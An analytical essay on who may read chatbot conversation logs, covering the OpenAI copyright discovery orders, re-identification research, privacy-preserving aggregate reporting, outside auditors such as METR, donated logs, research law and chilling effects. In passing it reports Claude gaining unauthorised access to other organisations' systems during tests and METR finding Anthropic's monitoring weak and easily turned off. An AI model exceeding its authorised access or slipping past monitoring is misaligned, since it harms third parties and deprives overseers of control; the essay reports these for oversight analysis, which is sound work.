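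OpenAI and the publishers then disagreed about how much of the sample the publishers could read. According to a later memorandum by OpenAI (2025), the company proposed on 30 October 2025 to search the sample for passages that matched the publishers' articles, hand over only the conversations it found, and use classifiers to describe the rest. The publishers' own expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations contained relevant output, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

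On 7 November, Wang instead ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million. She thought users had two safeguards, a protective order restricting what the lawyers could do with the logs and OpenAI's "exhaustive de-identification". In December she refused to reconsider. She considered chats unrelated to news relevant too, because OpenAI's defence relied partly on the many other things people do with ChatGPT.

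District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders requiring OpenAI to produce the chat logs in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. OpenAI had cited an appeals court ruling protecting the privacy of people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026) says Stein distinguished that case because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. On that reasoning, users would also find it hard to object if a safety regulator asked for de-identified logs.

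In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in sets of 78 million and 10 million, according to the ruling quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). This brought the total to 108 million. Christakis, in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes of "a further 108 million" conversations "in all", but that figure includes the first 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that the new logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026), in *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases*, report that the two sides still had to discuss how to protect users' privacy.

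In July, the publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). According to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026), the case was awaiting a ruling on summary judgment in early November.

OpenAI's search proposal would have worked better for copyright than for safety. Publishers have the text of their articles, so a computer can look for matching passages. A safety investigator has no copy of the harmful reply to search for, and its wording may differ every time.

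### What the redactions removed

OpenAI's procedure removed names, contact details, identifying numbers and passwords, but the company rejected the word "anonymization" for it. In a letter to Wang, OpenAI (2025) said the procedure was not designed to remove private facts that don't directly identify anyone, such as medical details, finances or confidential source code. It said it would try to strengthen the procedure if it had to produce the whole sample.

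The publishers soon complained of the opposite problem, excessive redaction. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* summarises filings alleging that billions of redactions had hidden the names of news outlets and reporters' bylines, making the logs hard to search. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Wang called the over-redaction "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work and redact less.

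A program that deletes people's names from conversations will tend to delete bylines, even though a byline may be the best sign that ChatGPT copied an article. Similarly, if a chatbot recommended a fatal dose, safety investigators would need the name of the medicine, the patient's age and weight, and any other illness the patient mentioned. Together, those details might identify the patient.

The first 20 million logs were for the publishers' outside lawyers and the technical consultants they hired, and Wang also gave access to the authors suing in the same litigation. Lawyers quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* doubted that anyone would re-identify users in this case. That seems right, because these readers are looking for copied articles and would risk punishment by the court if they misused anything else. But it means that much of the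 users' protection comes from limiting who can read the logs, and the same files would be far more dangerous on a public website.

The Times was more protective of its own staff's chats. It resisted producing about 82,000 of them, citing the burden and reporters' privilege, and Wang did not require it to. OpenAI argued that users outside the lawsuit deserved at least as much protection. This was a reasonable argument, since those users had no lawyer in court and most would never learn that their chats were in the sample.

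### How a story identifies its author

In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users, with their names replaced by numbers. New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. Search queries are usually a few words long. ChatGPT logs often contain more than 5,000 words, according to The Decoder, and may include addresses or passwords.

Ordinary facts can identify a person when combined. Suppose the man in the invented case lived in a city with a million adults. Perhaps one in ten is a man in his thirties, one in fifty has recently fallen out with a business partner, and one in twenty has a sister who drinks too much. If these facts are independent, about 100 people fit all three. One more detail that applies to one person in a hundred, such as a particular trade, would leave one likely candidate. His former business partner would need fewer details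 to recognise him, and an obituary could confirm the guess.

Replacing the city with a region and the trade with "self-employed" would make him harder to find. But if the chatbot had given him bad advice about winding up a restaurant, an investigator would need to know that he owned one.

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, 2026) measured how often people reveal private details to chatbots. The researchers collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot had shared through public links and that search engines or web archives had picked up. They discarded the chatbots' replies and searched the users' messages for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers. They then used a language model on their own computer to look for less obvious details, such as a mention of an illness or an employer.

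The researchers analysed 100,342 conversations and found private data in 8,131, or about 8%. Locations were the most common kind, followed by personal details such as names and jobs. Health information made up less than 4% of the disclosures. The researchers rated about three-quarters of the disclosures as low-risk, often because they consisted of one isolated detail, and 23% as high-risk or critical.

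Conversations of more than 15,000 characters had privacy problems 2.5 times as often as short ones, and 60% of the disclosures in them came in the last quarter. If the man's log followed this pattern, the final weeks, which an investigator would most want to read, would also be the hardest to anonymise.

Mollaeefar and colleagues point out that the true rate in private chats is probably higher than 8%, because people had considered these conversations fit to share. The study also left out religion, politics and sexual orientation, which users tend to reveal indirectly. Its automated method matched expert judgments 77.5% of the time, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

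Automatic redaction missed many private disclosures in WildChat, a published collection of a million ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to share them. Its makers used software to remove names before releasing it, but other researchers found that people had still revealed who they were through context.

Tracing someone from such details used to take a patient human investigator. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) automated the work in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. In their system, a language model lists the clues in a person's writing, such as a profession or a hobby. The system then searches a large set of profiles for similar ones, and a model compares the best candidates and decides whether any belongs to the same person. One of three tests tried to match accounts on the forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. In the most successful test, the system correctly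 matched 68% of the people, with nine in ten of its matches correct. The best older method found almost nobody at that level of accuracy.

Tianshi Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) tested data closer to a chatbot log. Anthropic had removed identifying details from 1,250 interviews that its AI conducted with professionals about their work, then published them. Li gave interviews with scientists to widely available language models that could search the web. The models linked six of 24 interviews to specific published research, which revealed the authors and in some cases the person interviewed.

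Scientists and forum users are easy to identify because they have written a lot in public. The invented man may have told nobody else about his debts, so a stranger's software might find nothing to match. But a safety agency can't know in advance which users have written publicly about the same things, and it can't take a log back after publishing it. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary from the technology site Techdirt, calls "anonymized data" "a gibberish term". That goes too far for files that a few lawyers read under a court order, but it is a sensible warning about publishing whole conversations.

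### Describing groups of conversations

An aggregate report avoids much of this risk because nobody outside the provider reads individual conversations. The simplest kind counts predefined events, such as conversations that mention suicide, so it will miss problems that nobody thought to count.

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find such problems, and Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described it in *Clio* in December 2024. A language model summarises each conversation under instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops any group with too few users or conversations, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Anthropic's staff might then see that a large group of users wanted help with debt, without reading what any of them wrote.

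Anthropic used Clio to study a million conversations. In a separate test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Clio also exposed a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. Each request might have looked harmless by itself, but the pattern was obvious once Clio grouped them.

Clio's protections depend on the models following their instructions. A summary could keep an odd detail that the checking model fails to notice. Someone could also get around the minimum group size by opening dozens of accounts and writing stories like the invented man's, until a group containing his conversation was large enough to appear. Raising the minimum would make this harder, but it would also hide more of the genuine problems.

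Researchers at Google tried to replace these precautions with a guarantee. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also groups conversations, but adds a measured amount of randomness when forming the groups and picking keywords to describe them. A model writes each description from the keywords alone, so it can't repeat a sentence from anyone's chat. The guarantee limits how much any one conversation can affect the output, even if the reader already knows a great deal about the person, so it also prevents the system from describing a problem that appears in only one conversation.

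### What OpenAI's mental-health estimates show

The best-known aggregate figures about chatbot users come from OpenAI. In October 2025 it estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users the following month, so those percentages come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

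A regulator can learn a lot from the share of users who show signs of being suicidal, without reading any chats. Suicidal users are common enough that a provider has no excuse for lacking a plan. If the share doubled in a month, the regulator would know to ask why. It could also compare providers if they all defined the signs in the same way.

But OpenAI chose the definition, built the detector and did the counting. If the detector wrongly flagged just 0.1% of 800 million users, it would produce 800,000 false alarms, two-thirds of the 1.2 million. If it missed half of the suicidal users, the estimate would be far too low. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its figures might change. To check the figures, someone outside the company would have to read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations.

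The estimates also leave out how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reported that an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as the company intended in 91% of more than a thousand difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI deliberately chose hard cases for the test, the published figures don't show whether the model also fails 9% of real users, which would mean more than 100,000 suicidal people a week receiving a poor answer. A count of poor answers in real conversations would be much more useful to a regulator and would reveal no more about any user.

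### The arithmetic of added noise

Even a count can expose someone. If a provider reports 41 suicidal users in a small town one week and 40 the next, after one resident has closed his account, his neighbours may infer that he was one of the 41. Differential privacy, which *Urania* uses, prevents this by adding random noise to the count before publication.

Differential privacy compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular person. A publishing method is differentially private if the probability of any given result differs between the two datasets by a factor of at most *e*^ε. The publisher chooses ε, the privacy parameter, and a smaller value gives more privacy. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.11, so a reader can infer very little from the published result about whether that person was in the data.

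Publishers often draw the noise for a count from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes small values more likely than large ones. Its scale is the maximum amount by which one person can change the count, divided by ε. If each person changes the count by at most one and ε is 0.1, the scale is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, and the standard deviation, which is the scale times the square root of two, is about 14.

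| True number of people | Range of the published number, 19 times out of 20 | Largest error in that range |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −27 to 33 | 1,000% |
| 300 | 270 to 330 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 999,970 to 1,000,030 | 0.003% |

This privacy protection barely affects the accuracy of large counts. OpenAI rounded its estimate to 0.15%, and rounding alone could hide a difference of 40,000 people in either direction, so noise with a standard deviation of 14 would make no practical difference.

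The published number is useless for detecting three deaths, and better-designed noise would not help. The guarantee lets one person change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.11, so three people can change it by a factor of at most about 1.35. Any number the provider publishes can therefore be only slightly better evidence for three deaths than for none.

A regulator could accept weaker privacy. With ε at 1, the standard deviation of the noise falls to about 1.4, and readers could usually tell three deaths from ten, but not three from two. But each person's data could change the probability of a result by a factor of 2.7, and the users who most need protection would bear the extra risk.

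Repeated reports make the problem worse because the privacy losses add up. Someone who appears in a count every week for a year affects 52 published numbers. To keep the total ε for the year at 0.1, the provider would have to raise the standard deviation of the noise in each weekly count to about 735. That much noise would barely change a count of a million, but it would hide a new fault that harmed 200 people.

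The provider also has to add more noise if it counts conversations instead of people. Someone who came back fifty times could change the total by fifty, so the noise would have to be fifty times as large. A provider that can identify accounts avoids this by counting each user once, but a sealed service such as Incognito Chat cannot identify them.

 

An exact national total would often be safe to publish, even if it were only three deaths, because the number alone doesn't identify anyone. The risk comes when the provider adds the month, the region and the users' ages, which are the details that would make the total informative. Readers also can't learn from a total, even an exact one, why the chatbot failed.

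Suppose a chatbot fails to show a crisis number to 4% of its 1.2 million suicidal users each week. That is 48,000 people, enough to detect the fault from a noisy count and later check whether a repair had worked. If the same chatbot encouraged three people to kill themselves, the noise would hide so small a count, and Clio would probably drop the group as too small. Even with their names removed, anyone who had known them might recognise their stories. A regulator can therefore learn about common harms from statistics, but for rare and grave ones somebody outside the provider has to read the conversations.

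## Access for auditors and safety researchers

A provider can overlook incidents in its own records even when searching for them. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the AI agent used in the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

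The four incidents happened in tests, not in customers' chats. The fourth turned up before METR had read anything, because preparing the files for an outsider was enough to expose the gap. A provider might also notice an incident but misclassify it, as hospitals often do, or leave it out of a report because it is embarrassing. Someone who sees only the finished report can't detect any of these failures.

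### What an auditor needs to see

Different questions require very different amounts of private information.

| Question | Data needed | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot respond safely to a suicidal user? | Scripted conversations, with no user data | A tester plays a man in debt |
| Did the provider judge its flagged cases correctly? | A sample of flagged conversations, with the provider's decisions | One evening's threat, and what a reviewer decided about it |
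| Do some users get worse over months of use? | Whole conversations over time, ideally linked to later events | All seven months, and his death |

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies using scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts. The study needed no ethics board approval because it involved no human participants. It included two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots, so the researchers could see whether an update changed the response. But they reached the models through a programming interface, without the companies' hidden instructions, so the apps might behave better or worse than the models tested.

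An auditor checking the reporting process has to read some real conversations, though perhaps not many, and she doesn't need the users' names. Suppose a provider's staff closed 10,000 flagged conversations as harmless last quarter, and she reads 300 of them, chosen at random. If she agrees with every decision, she can be about 95% confident that the staff misjudged fewer than 1% of the 10,000.

Reading conversations at random is a poor way for an auditor to find incidents that nobody flagged. If one conversation in 100,000 contains a serious failure, she would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. She would do better to run her own detection software over the provider's logs and read only the conversations it flags. This requires access to the logs, but software would do most of the reading.

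Studies of gradual harm need the most access. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a methods paper on AI use, describes research that uses historical logs to track changes in users' views, language or behaviour over long periods. A random sample of single conversations can't show that the man in the invented case grew more desperate between March and September. A researcher would have to link his conversations, which would make him easier to identify.

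### Questions in, totals out

One way to limit exposure is to let outsiders submit questions about the logs and receive only the results. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), its tool for grouping conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR, each covering about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

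The teams wrote questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" Claude answered each question for every conversation, and the software grouped the answers. Anthropic ran the queries on its own servers, and its staff checked every description before releasing it. No outside researcher saw a conversation. Anthropic could review the work for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people misuse Claude, but the teams could publish findings it disliked.

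The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations, whereas earlier research suggested that they mostly kept such work for themselves. Early results from Oxford suggest that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed. METR is studying how much time coding agents save, and its preliminary figures suggest that newer models save more. These findings are useful for understanding how people use AI, but none of the teams set out to check whether Anthropic had missed or misreported an incident.

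Anthropic also tested the trial's privacy protections by giving the results to specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they could not identify any user, but they linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users in a group, which will also hide more of the rare failures from auditors.

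An auditor would face other limits. Anthropic withheld or edited the groups that described how users had got around its safeguards. These groups covered about 3% to 4% of the conversations in each study. This was sensible, because publishing the methods would spread them, but an auditor checking the safeguards would need those groups. Each study also drew its own random sample from a fixed period, so nobody could follow one user for months.

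The more basic difficulty is that nobody can check Claude's answers against the conversations. Anthropic removed all the results for one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups. It also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The teams first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, but some that worked there failed on Claude conversations because Claude's users do less casual and creative writing. An audit would raise a further objection, because the company's own model would be judging the company's product.

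A secure room would deal with some of this. The auditor would read a small sample on the provider's premises, compare it with Claude's answers, and leave with her totals and notes but no copies. The US Census Bureau runs secure centres where approved researchers analyse confidential records, and its staff check the results before researchers take them out. A provider could get a similar effect without a room by running the auditor's software in a hardware enclave. In either case, the auditor, not the provider, should choose the sample.

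### Outsiders with an employee's access

A contract can let vetted outsiders see much more. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much a conclusion can depend on material that the public never sees.

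Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against its wishes was low. METR read the internal version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

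Those examples remain unpublished. They concerned how well Anthropic monitors its models, and there is no reason to assume that they were users' conversations. They may have included weaknesses mentioned in rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. According to that commentary, monitoring did not cover all use of agents and could easily be turned off. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the full version, to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data. A reader of the public report could therefore have overestimated the monitoring, and redacting users' names would not have prevented this.

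Anthropic could veto publication of that review and redact any part of it, though Jurkovic and colleagues state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. The terms have since improved. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Сизов (2026) reports in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, that six researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto but can require redactions in set categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

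METR has already used that last right. In November it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it listed the kinds of evidence METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

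Some redactions matter little. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in March, it saw five passages redacted from the public version and thought readers lost little without them. Only someone who has read the redacted text can judge that, so the right to comment on redactions is one of the most valuable terms in the contract.

The contract doesn't make METR a regulator. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify it. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced the new terms, which remove the veto but still let the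 company end the arrangement. Stein and colleagues worry that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects to relying on evaluators' private judgment at all. She argues that other researchers need to see the evidence and dispute it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Her argument is persuasive for test results and descriptions of safeguards, but it can't be the whole answer for users' conversations, because publishing them is the harm that confidentiality should prevent. When the evidence is a suicidal man's last messages, the public will have to trust somebody who has read them, so it is very important that the provider can't dismiss that person.

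### Logs that users donate

Users can also bypass the provider by exporting their conversations and giving them to researchers. The best example is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), in which Jared Moore and colleagues examined the logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group. The researchers sorted the 391,562 messages using 28 categories, such as whether a user seemed delusional or a chatbot claimed to have feelings.

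The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in about 21% of their messages. Such messages, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations. That could mean safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or that people who receive such messages keep talking. The logs don't show which explanation is right, but a random sample of short chats wouldn't have revealed the pattern. Because the donors had sought out a support group or a journalist, the study can't show how common these problems are among all users.

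Other collections have similar gaps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of vulnerable people's conversations with AI companions, started with 553 transcripts that users of Replika and Character.AI had donated. The researchers kept 145 after removing fictional role-play and very short exchanges. They could not see how a user had configured a Character.AI persona, so they could not tell whether a troubling reply came from the company's design or the user's. They added 386 transcripts from a controlled study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot each week for a month.

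Pooling datasets gives a larger sample but does not reduce the bias. For the AI Observatory, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other institutions combined seven existing datasets into 24,521 conversations with 52 models. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* quotes Shayne Longpre, who co-led the work: "No single company report tells the whole story." An independent collection is therefore useful even if it is imperfect.

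*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, recommends that companies build tools for donating chats to researchers. A good tool would let users remove passages before donating. The man in the invented case can no longer donate anything, but his family could donate his log if they unlocked his phone. His sister and his business partner, who also appear in the log, would have no say unless the researchers asked them.

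### What the law gives researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the strongest right of access now in force. It lets vetted researchers obtain internal data from online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large" because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator and must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU or a company's measures against them. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment.

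The Act was written for services that spread information to the public, and a private chat doesn't obviously qualify. The clearest way to bring a chatbot under the Act is through its search feature. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for designation. But designating that feature as a search engine would not necessarily give outsiders access to a seven-month conversation about debt and depression in which the chatbot never searched. A chatbot built into a designated social network, as Grok is on X, is a stronger case. Even then, the company can ask the regulator to change a request that would endanger trade secrets or the security of its service.

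A July 2025 amendment to California's SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual third-party audits from 2030, giving the small auditing industry time to grow (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). The legislature removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires developers to publish the extent to which they used outside evaluators, so a developer can comply by reporting that it used none. The audits would have checked whether companies followed their own safety protocols on catastrophic risks, so they might not have covered the man's death.

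Providers' terms often forbid attempts to get round a public chatbot's safeguards, so researchers who test chatbots this way may lose their accounts or be sued. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked companies to provide a "safe harbor" by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for good-faith research.

American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking statute. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it may not cover a study of whether a chatbot gives suicidal teenagers bad advice, since bad advice isn't a security flaw in the usual sense. In 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI trustworthiness research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from companies' control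 of their platforms, which an exemption would not change.

 

Once a researcher holds sensitive logs, someone may try to obtain them. The US offers an unusually strong protection, the certificate of confidentiality. Research funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) receives one automatically if it collects identifiable, sensitive information, and other researchers on health topics can apply. The holder may not disclose the information in any civil, criminal or other legal proceeding unless the participant consents. The protection continues after the study ends, but it has exceptions, notably for disclosures that other laws require, such as reports of child abuse or infectious disease.

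A certificate of confidentiality protects only the researchers' copy of a user's chats. Suppose a woman donates two years of chats about her drinking to a study with a certificate, and her husband's lawyer subpoenas the university during their divorce. The university must refuse, but the lawyer can still ask the chatbot company for the same chats. Certificates are also designed for research, so a commercial firm that audits a provider for compliance might not qualify for one. Legislators who wanted audits could give auditors' copies the same protection.

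### More readers, more leaks

One obvious objection to this access is that each new reader could leak what they read, and each new copy gives thieves another target. Even careful organisations face this danger. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it regards both as near misses.

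Defenders of outside access reply that strangers already read some of these conversations. Christakis found that providers share chat data with cloud companies, analytics firms, human-review vendors and customer-support systems. Contracts and data protection law usually restrict what these firms may do, but users can rarely find out which firms are involved. Of the five chatbots he studied, only Gemini prominently displayed a warning not to type anything a reviewer should not see.

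Some sharing of chatbot users' data is unrelated to safety. For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan and Vekaria typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen shared information with at least one outside company. Three sent readable text from both the prompt and the reply to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records how visitors use a website.

Contractors can also misuse their access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip in April 2026. The contractors did not reach customer data.

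A provider that hires outside reviewers for its own purposes can't consistently cite privacy to exclude every auditor. More readers could still do harm, though, and a user who objects to those reviewers may reasonably object to auditors as well. The added risk depends mostly on how the access is designed. An auditor who reads 300 excerpts with users' names removed, on a monitored computer at the provider's office, adds little risk. An auditor who takes a copy of the logs away creates a second archive that hackers can steal and lawyers can subpoena.

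## Whether the prospect of disclosure silences users and companies

People may also change what they write to an AI if an auditor, a judge or a police officer can read it. Supporters of a privilege, opponents of police reporting and companies that sell sealed chats all predict that users will confide less. A similar prediction is that companies will prefer not to examine their logs if plaintiffs and regulators can use whatever the companies find. Both predictions are plausible, but much of the evidence is indirect.

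### Therapists' warnings and homicide

After the *Tarasoff* ruling, most American states either required or allowed therapists to act on patients' threats. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, found that the mandatory laws raised homicide rates by about 5%, or roughly 0.4 killings a year per 100,000 people. If he is right, laws meant to protect potential victims have led to more killings, presumably because dangerous people went without effective treatment.

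An earlier version, part of Edwards's doctoral dissertation, *Adverse Consequences of Tort and Statutory Law* (2011), describes the method in full. The study covers the fifty states and Washington, DC, from 1981 to 2003 and compares each state's homicide rate before and after its law changed. The model accounts for national trends, each state's own trend, and factors such as unemployment, police spending, suicide and cocaine. Because states changed their laws in different years, a national crime wave alone would not produce the result.

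The estimated increase in killings is 4.6% if a law is counted from its first full year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 9%. If the law is counted from the year it passed, the estimate is 6%, with an interval of zero to 12%. The increase is larger, at 10% to 13%, for killings by someone other than a stranger, which therapists have the best chance of foreseeing. The laws did not clearly predict car theft, larceny or robbery, so the increase probably does not just reflect a general rise in crime.

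The study's main weakness is that Edwards observed no patients. Patients might hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, but therapists might also turn away risky patients or stop asking about violence. Edwards leaves open which of these happened, and only the first two would mean that patients had fallen silent.

The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Edwards cites a British estimate that people recently in contact with mental health services commit about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar, that group would have to commit 50% more homicides to raise the total by 5%. People who avoided treatment because of the law could account for some of the rise, but the effect would still be very large for a change in confidentiality rules.

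Some of the detailed results do not fit the theory. In four states where a court had only signalled that it would impose the duty, killings by people other than strangers fell by about 16% to 18%, though this might be chance in so few states. The dissertation also checks whether the laws predict manslaughter, which they should not, because it is unplanned. But the table for this check repeats almost every figure from the main homicide table, apparently by mistake. A second version of the check, using different dates for court rulings, found no clear effect.

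Edwards recommends replacing mandatory duties to warn with permission to warn, or with no duty. His estimate for states that only permit warnings is close to zero, but it is too imprecise to rule out a 5% increase. The study therefore doesn't establish that permission is safer than a duty.

Nobody seems to have published a replication. One would be worthwhile because econometricians have since shown that this method can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect changes in the years after adoption. The method then partly uses early adopters as a comparison group for later ones. For now, the study is a reason to take the risk of silence seriously, but its 5% estimate is too uncertain to use in designing a law for chatbots.

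### What patients hold back

Surveys of therapists offer some evidence that patients became less open. Edwards cites one from 1978 in which 25% of therapists reported that patients had become more reluctant to discuss violence, and another from 1993 in which 60% thought patients were at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive matters. But therapists disliked the duty, which exposed them to lawsuits, so they had a reason to exaggerate its harm. They also could not know what patients had left unsaid.

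Cheon and colleagues cite research by Richards and others (2019), which found that fear of coercive intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. When a suicidal person fears a referral, they may be afraid of police at the door or a locked ward rather than of a stranger reading their messages.

In an American trial published in 1997, Carol Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 562 high-school students to hear one of three versions of a recorded doctor's appointment. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would be willing to come back, compared with 62% when the doctor mentioned exceptions and 53% when the doctor said nothing about confidentiality. Mentioning exceptions therefore deterred some teenagers, but fewer than saying nothing did. This is good evidence of what teenagers say they would do in an imaginary appointment, but weaker evidence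 of how real patients behave.

### What chatbot users say and what they do

Robbins argues that people already disclose sensitive matters to services that have no privilege, and surveys support this. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private, and 82% called such conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Yet 47% said they had discussed health with ChatGPT, 35% had discussed their finances and 13% had asked for legal guidance.

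These figures show that many people confide without a privilege, but they don't measure how much more people would say with one. Someone who asks about a rash but leaves out the affair that makes her worry about it would count among the 47%, even though she withheld the most important fact. Robbins is right that no one has shown that a privilege would increase candour, but no one has ruled it out either.

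His point also applies less to a duty to report users to the police. Few people know the law of privilege, so its absence may not affect what they write. An arrest is much easier to notice. Cheon and colleagues report that in September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities, who arrested her for making written threats. Cheon and colleagues also examined the policies of six AI companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that decide a referral. Users are therefore reacting to guesses about the rules, and might behave differently under a well-publicised duty.

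People in crisis may react more strongly to the prospect of disclosure than the average user. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had recently struggled with their mental health and had turned to AI for comfort or advice (*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*). Most already had professional care, and their most common reason for using AI was not wanting to burden other people. But 21% feared what might happen if they told a professional. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis.

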